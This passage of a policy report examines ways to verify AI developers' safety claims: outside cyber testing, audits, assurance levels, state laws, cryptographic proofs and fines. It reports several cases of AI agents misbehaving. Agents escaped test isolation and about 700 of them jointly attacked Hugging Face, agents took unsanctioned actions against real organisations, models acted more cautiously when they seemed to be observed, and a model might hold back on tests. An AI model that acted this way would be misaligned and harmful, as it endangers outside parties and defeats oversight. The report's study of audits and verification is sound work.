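Both OpenAI and Irregular found Astra to be a large improvement over Sol, but they differed at the top of the scale. OpenAI rated Astra Critical partly because it broke out of a browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system, while Irregular, according to Socket, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Experts led OpenAI's assessments and may have got more out of the model. Irregular's Elite level had only seven tasks. A model able to solve a fifth of such tasks would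 fail all seven about 21 percent of the time, so Irregular's score of zero on them is weak evidence against OpenAI's rating.

Sol scored no worse on tasks labeled hard than on those labeled easy, so the labels may not reflect what is difficult for a model.

In December, AISI published results from a tougher test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which implies a true success rate of at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, and Sol failed every time. These results are consistent with OpenAI's decision in September to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical.

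AISI's test may have overstated or understated the models' abilities. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a mistake in AISI's router settings gave the models a better starting position than intended. The network also had no security staff to respond to an attack, and AISI had turned off one of the Windows defences because it clashed with the simulation. However, AISI thinks that bigger budgets, better software around the model or a human helper could improve the results. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the released model has stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. That limits what the test shows about ordinary customers, but not about someone who steals the model or gets past its safeguards.

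Outside testers can also cause harm. In one of its hacking tests, AISI ran a single challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's Sol with its hacking filters off. These counts don't show that Mythos 5 is more prone to such actions unless each model made a similar number of runs. OpenAI published the same count for Sol, but took it from AISI's findings, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI also noted that the agents had no explicit instructions about how they could use the internet, which AISI identified as a possible cause.

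### Auditing records and staff

These tests cannot show whether a developer ran the tests in its system card as described or left out results it disliked. To check this, outsiders need access to the firm's records and the chance to question its staff. METR came close to having such access in August 2026, when it investigated a July incident in which agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

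METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They interviewed nine researchers and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and private reasoning. They concluded that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

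OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR objected that the set was incomplete, and OpenAI then supplied 1,196, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random, tried to trace each to a transcript, and estimated from the results that its dataset covered a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board. An auditor could use the same method on a system card by picking test runs at random from the developer's computer logs and checking that each appears in the published results.

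The investigation had serious weaknesses, most of which METR reports itself. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One instance of Sol missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. METR saw no sign that Sol had lied to protect other agents, but isn't confident it would have noticed.

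METR's findings also can't confirm OpenAI's own report on the incident. OpenAI based that report partly on METR's work, so agreement between the two proves little. METR didn't see the report before publication, and checking its claims was outside the agreed scope. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for fuller independent investigations that would look for causes in a model's training. METR thinks these could take weeks or months.

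### Four levels of assurance

Readers need to know how thorough an audit was before they can rely on its conclusion. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time | Typical access | What it can catch | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; anything the firm hides |
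| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and test logs; decision records; staff interviews | Careless practice; selective reporting of favourable results | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and internal messages about safety | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
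| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several independent teams, unannounced inspections, and proofs built into hardware and software | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading detection |

Checking whether a developer reported a score honestly requires an audit at AAL-2 or higher. At AAL-2, auditors rerun a sample of the developer's tests to see whether it carried them out as described. They also compare statistical patterns in the models' outputs to confirm that the audited model is the one on sale. At AAL-1, auditors mostly take the developer's statements on trust.

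The levels also show how easily an accurate audit of some systems can give a false picture of the whole company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error". For example, an auditor might examine a firm's best-protected product and miss a riskier model that only its staff use. METR found that about 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack on Hugging Face ran on an internal research model that OpenAI said it didn't intend to release. An audit of only OpenAI's released models would have missed that model.

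By this measure, AISI's pre-release tests resemble AAL-1. METR's investigation is harder to place, because METR had unredacted transcripts and staff interviews, as in a deeper audit, but it had only six days and covered one incident.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year, and AAL-4 isn't yet feasible. The levels are a proposal, and nobody has shown that auditors working at AAL-2 would catch a firm that reported selectively. Many of the contributors work for organisations that test AI models or advise on audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in demand for audits.

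### What the rules require

In early December 2026, a state agency can't simply ask for an audit report on a new system card, because the main rules are either voluntary or not yet in effect:

| Measure | Status | Outside checks |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | Law; audits start in 2028 | Requires a yearly independent audit |
| California, SB 813 | Signed in September 2026; criteria due by 1 May 2027 | State certifies "independent verification organizations" to assess models for safety |
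| California, AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026; first steps due by 1 December 2027 | State registers AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity |
| White House accord | Voluntary pledge by six firms, September 2026 | Firms will work with an outside auditor or evaluator |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Would embed outside evaluators in developers' offices |
| California expert panel | Recommendations, November 2026 | Would require independent testing and license the verifiers |

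Only Illinois has made audits compulsory. In *United States*, the lawyer Tam describes them as compliance audits, which check whether a firm met its obligations. A firm with a vague safety framework could therefore pass without anyone repeating its tests. New York requires no audits, but it has launched an evaluation centre at Binghamton University with $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems itself and help the state review firms' safety frameworks.

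California's two new laws deal with auditors rather than developers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed a June draft that had two kinds of standard. A minimum standard would test whether a model met state law's requirements, and an advanced one whether it went substantially beyond them. Auditors could lose their registration for misrepresentations, conflicts of interest or poor records. A developer would not be liable merely for missing a standard. These details may have changed before the governor signed the bill. The draft gave the work to the Business and Consumer Services Agency, but the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* gives it to the Government Operations Agency.

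That order, from 18 September, also asked experts whether large developers should have to host verifiers in their offices and have their transparency reports and risk assessments independently verified. Verifying the reports and assessments would matter most to an analyst because it would cover the test results themselves. The panel reported in November and, according to CalMatters, recommended licensing auditors, revoking the licences of those who lack independence or technical skill, and considering a system in which state officials choose the auditor for each evaluation. Legislators have not yet acted on these recommendations.

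The White House accord commits OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR. A firm could arguably keep that promise by hiring one evaluator for one narrow test. NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation. But *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that the code of practice requires independent assessments in some situations, though only for firms that sign it.

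### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

An outside check is worth more if the developer can't punish the checker for a bad result. In a well-known failure, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while earning millions from it in consulting fees, and ignored signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie cite research finding that this kind of dependence biases financial audits in management's favour.

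Refusing a fee doesn't free an auditor from pressure to please the developer. METR took no payment for its work at OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models, which is roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimate a whole AAL-1 audit would cost. METR has disclosed that such benefits encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies", and Rif Saurous, who works there, told California senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to make firms want to work with them again. METR needs to use the models to do its work, so if OpenAI didn't provide free use, someone else would have to pay for it.

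Koivula and Tlaie would have developers pay into a shared fund, run by an independent nonprofit that chooses and pays the assessors. They suggest that each firm contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. This would raise about $10 million to $50 million from each of the top firms, enough for at most 10 to 50 AAL-2 audits at the estimated price. Firms could still refuse to contribute unless a law required it. California's idea of assigning auditors goes further, because it would prevent firms from shopping for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited firm to pay for audits at AAL-3 and above.

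Developers get more leverage over outside auditors from controlling access than from paying them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". METR worked on seven questions at OpenAI within dates that OpenAI set. An assigned and well-paid auditor would face the same limits unless the law specified what the firm must hand over. Brundage and colleagues suggest that when a firm refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. An analyst can apply the same principle to a developer that declines to answer questions.

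Embedding evaluators in a firm would give them better access but could make them less independent. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, an emerita law professor at Newcastle University, calls embedding auditors "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". METR's staff are not embedded, but they share a building with some AI company employees, and some have close personal relationships with them.

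People with the necessary skills often have such ties. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that experts' careers have probably crossed. Dean Ball, for example, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* and advised on the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, and has since joined OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between developers and auditors.

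A developer's control over publication can undo the benefits of giving outside evaluators good access. OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times, but OpenAI allowed only thirty such quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage firms from inviting investigators again. It acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls while drafting, though it stands by its conclusions.

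METR responded by stating at the start of its report that, apart from the removals noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and lets readers know whether the published version is misleading, so an analyst should look for one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the firm won't remove findings from its embedded evaluators' reports for being unfavourable, but it will keep the right to remove security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information. Edwards expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial. In June, Anthropic had proposed that the law should let evaluators publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of the developer's conduct during the review.

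Some evaluators publish full reports on their own websites, and an analyst should read those as well as the summary in the system card. In AISI's report on Astra's supply-chain attacks, for example, the comparison with Sol came out the opposite way from OpenAI's browsing and workplace results. Few of these evaluators report all the details about access, selection and pay listed in the Audit Cards template.

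### Whether the science is ready

Even fully independent auditors may have no reliable way to measure what they need to know. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher on AI evaluation, told NPR that people still can't effectively evaluate even the simplest form of AI. She added that evaluating a whole system, or several agents working together, introduces more sources of variation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of a test.

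A model may also behave differently for auditors. In August 2026, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. The differences were small on average, but the models gave more cautious answers to users who appeared to be AI company employees. If embedded evaluators also look like employees to the model, they may see better behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they recognised the person, but newer ones don't. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that the field doesn't know how to solve this problem.

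Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample how a model behaves when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt replies that this can't reveal new problems before they happen. Chiodo also argues that auditors need to talk to staff more than they need to read documents, and that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role in the development team. Few organisations could field such a team. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored SB 813, estimates that there are a few dozen evaluation organisations worldwide.

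Supporters of audits don't claim that the tests are good enough, but Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluations are still among the best evidence the industry has about safety. A stronger argument for audits rests on the distinction Brundage and colleagues draw between evaluating a model and verifying a claim. Nobody can yet say with confidence what a score on a hacking test implies about real attacks, but an auditor with the logs can establish today whether a developer used the final snapshot, how many attempts it allowed and whether it published every result. Most of an analyst's questions about a system card are of this kind. Doubts about evaluation science therefore weaken the case for audits that certify a model as safe much more than the case for audits that check the developer's account of its own tests.

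Audits can also fail because their scope is too narrow. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, cites a 2021 New York City law that required audits of hiring software but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The group warns that badly designed assessments could "do more to protect AI companies than people". A firm that passed an AAL-1 audit, for instance, could advertise this to customers who don't know how little that level examines.

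Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote that paper, also worries about what happens when an evaluator finds a problem. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes her saying that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". California's panel would pair independent testing with a state power to order an emergency shutdown, and some of the bills in Congress would also create ways to suspend a dangerous system.

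## Attestation by signature and by technical proof

An attestation comes with the result, while an audit depends on what the developer lets outsiders see and how long it lets them stay. The analyst can hold someone responsible for a signed statement, and she can check a technical proof on her own computer.

### An officer's signature

The best-known model for personal signatures is the certification of company financial reports. The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after frauds at Enron and other firms whose executives said they had not known about them. Under section 302, the chief executive and chief financial officer must certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that they have read it, that as far as they know it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position. They also accept responsibility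 for the internal controls that should bring problems to their attention, and confirm that they have told the auditors about serious weaknesses in those controls and any fraud by managers.

An officer who signs such a statement cannot later say that the report was someone else's job. Because officers vouch for the controls as well as the figures, they have to ask questions before signing, and many first make the head of each division sign for that division's numbers. If the report is false, prosecutors can use the statement against the officer who signed it, but they still have to prove what the officer knew. Knowingly certifying a false report carries up to ten years in prison, or twenty if the offence is wilful. In the first trial of a chief executive under the act, in 2005, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the healthcare company HealthSouth, although several of his former finance chiefs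 had pleaded guilty.

California's SB 53, the model for the New York and Illinois laws, doesn't require an officer to certify a system card. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required a yearly statement of compliance signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and a description of how that person had checked compliance. An earlier draft put the statement under penalty of perjury. The EU's AI Act requires a signed declaration, with the signatory's name and position, for "high-risk" systems such as software that screens job applicants, but this requirement doesn't cover safety tests of general-purpose models.

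A certificate for a system card could state that each score came from the model version named beside it, and that the firm had left out no result that would change its conclusion. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic contradicted itself about which snapshots it had tested. An officer personally answerable for the card would have had good reason to get that corrected.

Certification would probably work less well for AI safety tests than for financial accounts. Finance chiefs can certify that accounts are fair because detailed accounting rules define what "fair" means. Without such rules, an officer could honestly certify a weak safety test. Officers might also leave out anything they weren't sure of, which a law with few requirements for what a report must contain would allow.

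### Vouching for withheld details

Third parties can also sign attestations. When Reed and colleagues scored system cards, they counted a missing detail as disclosed if the developer had withheld it for security reasons and a third party had attested to it. In such cases, readers have the attestation but cannot see the detail itself.

Brundage and colleagues point out that auditors in other industries routinely review confidential material and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on. They propose that the company's board, and in some cases regulators, get the full report, while the public may get a redacted version. An official who finds an attestation in a system card should therefore ask whether her agency can see the full report. Brundage and colleagues also want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions are no longer met, because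 a change to the model can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

Suppose Alder, the fictional firm, withholds the prompts it used on its biology test, and a government institute writes that it "received documentation of the elicitation". The analyst learns only that some documentation exists. She would learn much more if the institute wrote that its staff had read every prompt, rerun 50 of the 200 questions on the helpful-only copy in March, and got a score consistent with Alder's. The institute could also state that its finding would lapse if Alder retrained the model.

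### A fingerprint of the weights

A technical proof starts by identifying the model. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long, which serves as its fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that share one. Nobody can recover the file from its fingerprint, so a developer can publish the fingerprint of its weights without revealing them. If Anthropic had printed a fingerprint beside each biology score in the Mythos 5.1 card, readers would have known which scores came from the same snapshot.

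The fingerprint covers only what the developer feeds into the function. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so fingerprints of their weights would match even though their filters differ. To identify the product that customers use, a developer would have to include the filters, system prompt and settings. An outsider can't compute the fingerprint of weights she doesn't have, so she needs other evidence that the fingerprinted model is the one that was tested.

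### A test inside protected hardware

Protected hardware can supply that evidence. Some chips can run software in an *enclave*, a sealed area whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the computer's owner can't read or alter it. The chip also holds a signing key that nobody can extract.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a way to run safety benchmarks in an enclave when the developer and the auditor don't trust each other:

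1. The enclave starts, and the chip signs a record of the software inside it together with a new encryption key. Both parties check the signature and compare the software with a published version.
2. The developer encrypts its weights with that key and uploads them. The auditor does the same with the test code and questions, so neither sees the other's secrets.
3. The enclave fingerprints the weights, code and questions, and then runs the test in a sandbox so that nothing either party uploaded can tamper with the record.
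4. The chip signs a statement that ties the fingerprints to the final score, and the enclave publishes it in a public log.
5. Customers later use the model in another enclave, which loads the weights only if their fingerprint matches the one in the log. Each reply comes with a signature that links it to the model, the prompt and the score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and ran three general benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The enclaves had no graphics processor (GPU), so the model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. The paper's introduction gives the cost as 21.7 times that of a GPU, but its price table lists $5.80 per 100,000 tokens in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of about 48. The lower figure matches the cost of using the same processors without an enclave.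 The researchers expect enclaves that include GPUs to reduce the overhead to as little as five times. At the time of writing, however, such enclaves couldn't span several GPUs, and the largest models need many.

To fit the model into memory, the researchers compressed its weights to 4 bits each. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general knowledge test and the less compressed version on the GPU scored 58.9 percent, although the GPU version also had a larger context. The protocol lets a developer test the small copy and then serve the full model, after proving that the enclave made the copy from the full model. This would be a problem in tests for dangerous abilities, because customers would get a stronger model than the one with the signed score.

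Readers also have to trust the chip's maker. Researchers have broken into enclaves by observing side effects of the computation and by tricking the memory system. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test on several vendors' hardware so that readers can choose which vendor to trust, but then a flaw in any one vendor's hardware could leak the weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds that this approach ties a developer to particular GPUs and doesn't extend to Google's and Amazon's own AI chips. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announced research on such hardware for another purpose, protecting the company's model weights and its users' data.

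### Proof without revealing the model

A *zero-knowledge proof* removes the need to trust a chip. It convinces a reader that a model with a given fingerprint produced a given output, without showing her the weights. The prover rewrites the model's calculation as a very long list of equations and commits to all the intermediate values, so that it can't change them later. It then combines the equations into polynomials, which the verifier checks at random points. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks from N numbers, a false calculation passes a check with probability at most

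d / N

In a system called Sable, N is about 2^124 for most checks. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the total chance that a false proof passes at 2^−103, or about one in 10^31, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

These proofs are slow to generate. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching them to benchmark scores. The largest language model it tested had 250,000 parameters, and a proof took about 46 minutes (2,781 seconds). Each generated token needs its own proof, so a 100-token answer would take more than three days on one machine, though several machines could share the work. A later system, zkLLM, handled a model with 7 billion parameters. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM took 388.3 seconds for one inference.

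On 2 November 2026, Anthropic published FlashProve, which it built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that FlashProve generates proofs for replies from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. One GPU handles about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), Anthropic says an earlier system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens on the same model.

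| System | Largest model | Measured cost | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per token | Yes |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 (enclave) | 8 billion, compressed | About 48 times the GPU price | Yes, if the chip is secure |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 400 billion, about 17 billion in use per token | 72 to 94 times ordinary GPU time | Yes, but not the model's architecture |
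| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 41 to 50 times ordinary GPU time | No |

The last two overheads aren't comparable, because Anthropic measured FlashProve against the time that widely used software takes to process the same text, while Solberg measured Sable against his own software. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only models whose weights are already public.

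At these speeds, a developer could already prove its results on some short safety tests. Suppose OpenAI ran the 322-question virology test ten times on a model the size of Maverick, and each question and answer fitted into 1,024 tokens, the most that FlashProve can handle. One GPU could produce the 3,220 proofs in about eight hours. At 17 seconds per proof, the analyst would need about 15 hours to check them on a computer with 24 processor threads. But a model that reasons at length before answering would exceed 1,024 tokens, and a single attempt at a hacking test can use millions of tokens.

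The proofs also cover a slightly different model. Ordinary AI software rounds its arithmetic in ways that vary with the hardware and with what else the computer is processing. A proof needs exact whole numbers, so both FlashProve and Sable use a whole-number copy of the model. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the copy's preferred token at every position. This mismatch comes from the difference in arithmetic and is not a sign of cheating. Solberg's copies of two models scored within 1.7 points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. A copy that close could replace the original in a benchmark, but an honest developer often couldn't prove that its model produced a customer's reply unless it served the copy too.

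Song's preprint tries to solve this by leaving the served model alone and checking a random sample of its computation. If a share s of the computation is false, k random checks all miss it with probability

(1 − s)^k

If a provider cheats on half of the computation (s = 1/2), 105 checks all miss it with probability 2^−105. Song chose 105 because a cheating provider could make up to 2^64 attempts, which would still give it only a 2^−41 chance of passing. To catch cheating on a tenth of the computation, Song needs 691 checks in each group, which takes 6.6 times as much work. Under the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song, who works independently, completed the full proof at this setting only for a small model with 0.6 billion parameters.

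### One score, followed to the customer

Alder reports in its system card that its released model scored 31 percent on 200 questions about laboratory troubleshooting. Suppose Alder reruns the test using Schnabl and colleagues' protocol, and a government institute supplies the questions.

| Step | What the analyst can check | What she still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Alder fingerprints the released weights | The card and the public log show the same fingerprint | Alder's word that the filters and system prompt, if it left them out, haven't changed |
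| The institute uploads the questions and test code | The fingerprints of both | The institute's judgement, and that Alder never trained on the questions |
| The enclave runs the test | The chip's signature and the published software | The chip's maker |
| The chip signs the score of 31 percent | The signature ties the score to the weights and the test | That Alder didn't abandon earlier runs with higher scores |
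| Alder serves the model | The signature on each reply | Any reply that came without one |

The log could close the gap in the fourth row if it recorded every test that started as well as every score. For the last row, South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge the developer to prove which model produced a past reply. If the analyst picks 300 replies at random and Alder proves that the right model produced them all, the 3/n rule lets her be 95 percent confident that Alder swapped the model in no more than about 1 percent of replies. She has to choose the replies after Alder has sent them, because otherwise Alder could use the right model only when it expected a challenge.

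The technical proof is also incomplete for Alder's more informative scores. The helpful-only copy scored 36 percent, or 41 percent with web search. Alder made that copy by further training, which changed the weights, so its fingerprint doesn't match that of the model on sale. The analyst has only Alder's statement that the two have about the same ability. The enclave can't prove what a search engine returned either. She therefore has the strongest proof for the 31 percent score, which understates what the model could do for someone who got past its refusals.

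### What a proof cannot show

A valid signature or proof shows that the developer ran a particular test on a particular model, but not that the test was any good. The proof for a ten-question quiz would be just as valid as one for a test that virologists had spent a year writing. South and colleagues acknowledge this, describing a verifiable attestation as "only as useful as the evaluation itself". Results are also much harder to prove for some tests than for others. If an AI model marks the answers, the proof has to cover the marking too, and if the model being tested writes code, it has to cover running that code.

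Proof helps a little more with elicitation. The test code includes the prompts, time limits and number of attempts, so the fingerprint fixes them. An auditor who can read the code knows how hard the developer tried, but she can't tell whether someone else would have got more out of the model. Anthropic could have attached a valid proof to either of its scores for Mythos 5.1 on harmful side tasks, the lower one with extended reasoning or the higher one without it. A proof would also be valid if the model had recognised the test and held back.

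An officer could at least certify that the firm had used the best elicitation methods it knew and had published the highest score it got. No technical proof can establish that, so the analyst would be relying on the officer's honesty and on the consequences of signing a false certificate.

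## Penalties for false or misleading statements

A developer that publishes a false safety result in the United States can face penalties under two kinds of law. New state AI laws forbid false statements about certain risks, and older consumer protection laws forbid any business from deceiving the public. California has both kinds, and it relied on its consumer protection law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the company's safety assurances.

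### What SB 53 forbids

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. ZwillGen notes that large developers also may not make such a statement about whether they have complied with their own safety frameworks.

The Attorney General would have to prove that the developer made a statement on one of these subjects, that it was false or misleading, and that the error was material. SB 53 doesn't define "material". In American financial law, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, and a court might apply a similar test to a regulator or customer who reads a system card. An incorrect test date would rarely be material, but reporting a score on the wrong side of a threshold would be.

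The ban exempts a statement if the developer made it in good faith and it was also reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that sincerely believed a score nobody had checked might meet the first condition but not the second.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. It applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lied about its model would break the law but face no fine under it. Large developers can also be liable for failing to publish a required document or follow their own frameworks.

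Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to a committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025), the amendments included the good-faith exception and a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Legislators also removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, which could affect outside testers working under contract. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, the bill had required audits starting in 2030, which would have given the young auditing industry time to grow. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, linked the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

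A good argument for the exception is that safety testing is uncertain. A developer can honestly report that a model lacks an ability that somebody later brings out with better prompts, and risking a fine for that would give it a reason to publish less. A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, an online explainer, thought that the ban had this effect even with the exception, because a company that avoids talking about catastrophic risk can't make a false statement about it.

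SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but the summaries can be vague. If Alder, the fictional firm, writes that its model "does not reach our threshold", the Attorney General would struggle to prove the sentence false. If it writes that the released model scored 31 percent on 200 questions, the Attorney General could check the claim against the test logs. The ban on false or misleading statements therefore creates more legal risk for a developer that reports its results precisely.

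In February 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the first public accusation under SB 53, a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards to prevent models with high hacking ability from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said that the model had triggered this requirement and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put the safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous".

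Ambiguity helps a developer in such a dispute, because it can argue that its reading was reasonable. According to the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, California still has to decide, among other things, how detailed frameworks should be. A detailed framework gives the state more to enforce, so a cautious lawyer might advise against writing one. The Attorney General appears to have announced no penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026, in this case or any other.

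### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act also penalizes false statements by large frontier developers. The state's Attorney General enforces the act, and the maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The yearly audits under Illinois's SB 315, which start in 2028, could do more than a fine to expose false statements. If a developer tested the wrong snapshot, an auditor in Illinois might already have recorded it, while officials in California would have to discover it themselves. How often auditors catch such errors will depend on whether they examine test records or only check that the right documents exist.

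Article 101 of the EU's AI Act works differently. The European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and that it did one of these things:

- broke the act's rules for general-purpose models;
- failed to answer a formal request for documents or information, or gave an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
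- ignored a measure that the Commission had requested, such as restricting a model;
- refused the Commission access to a model that it wanted to evaluate.

The article doesn't mention false statements to the public. To fine a firm for publishing a misleading system card in Europe, the Commission would have to show that the firm had broken one of its duties under the act, or ask it about the result and receive a misleading answer. The Commission can also fine a firm for an incomplete answer, which SB 53 doesn't clearly allow. Under the act's original timetable, the Commission's power to impose these fines began on 2 August 2026.

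### What the fines would cost

Take a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, which earns about $4.6 million an hour. The table compares the maximum fine for one violation with that revenue:

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of yearly revenue | Time needed to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.0025% | 13 minutes |
| RAISE Act, later violations | $3 million | 0.0075% | 39 minutes |
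| SB 53 before the amendments | $10 million | 0.025% | 2 hours 11 minutes |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | $1.2 billion | 3% | 11 days |

The European maximum is 1,200 times the Californian one. The €15 million figure does not affect this firm's maximum, because it exceeds 3 percent of turnover only when turnover is below €500 million.

Whether a fine deters a lie also depends on the chance of getting caught. If a firm gains G from a false statement and has a probability q of paying a fine F, the fine alone outweighs the gain only if

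F > G / q

Suppose an honest report would delay a release by four weeks, and the new model would add 2 percent to the firm's revenue. Lying would be worth about $62 million. If the chance of a fine is 10 percent, the fine would have to exceed about $620 million to deter lying. California's maximum is far too low, while Europe's is high enough if the Commission would impose at least half of it.

The calculation leaves out most of what a firm would lose. SB 53's cap applies to each violation, so a system card with 20 false statements could cost $20 million. The firm might also lose customers, investors and staff, and regulators would stop trusting its statements. These losses would come from the exposure of the false statements, so they would be much the same if the maximum fine were $10 million or zero. California's penalty probably matters most because it gives the Attorney General a reason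 to investigate.

### General law on deception

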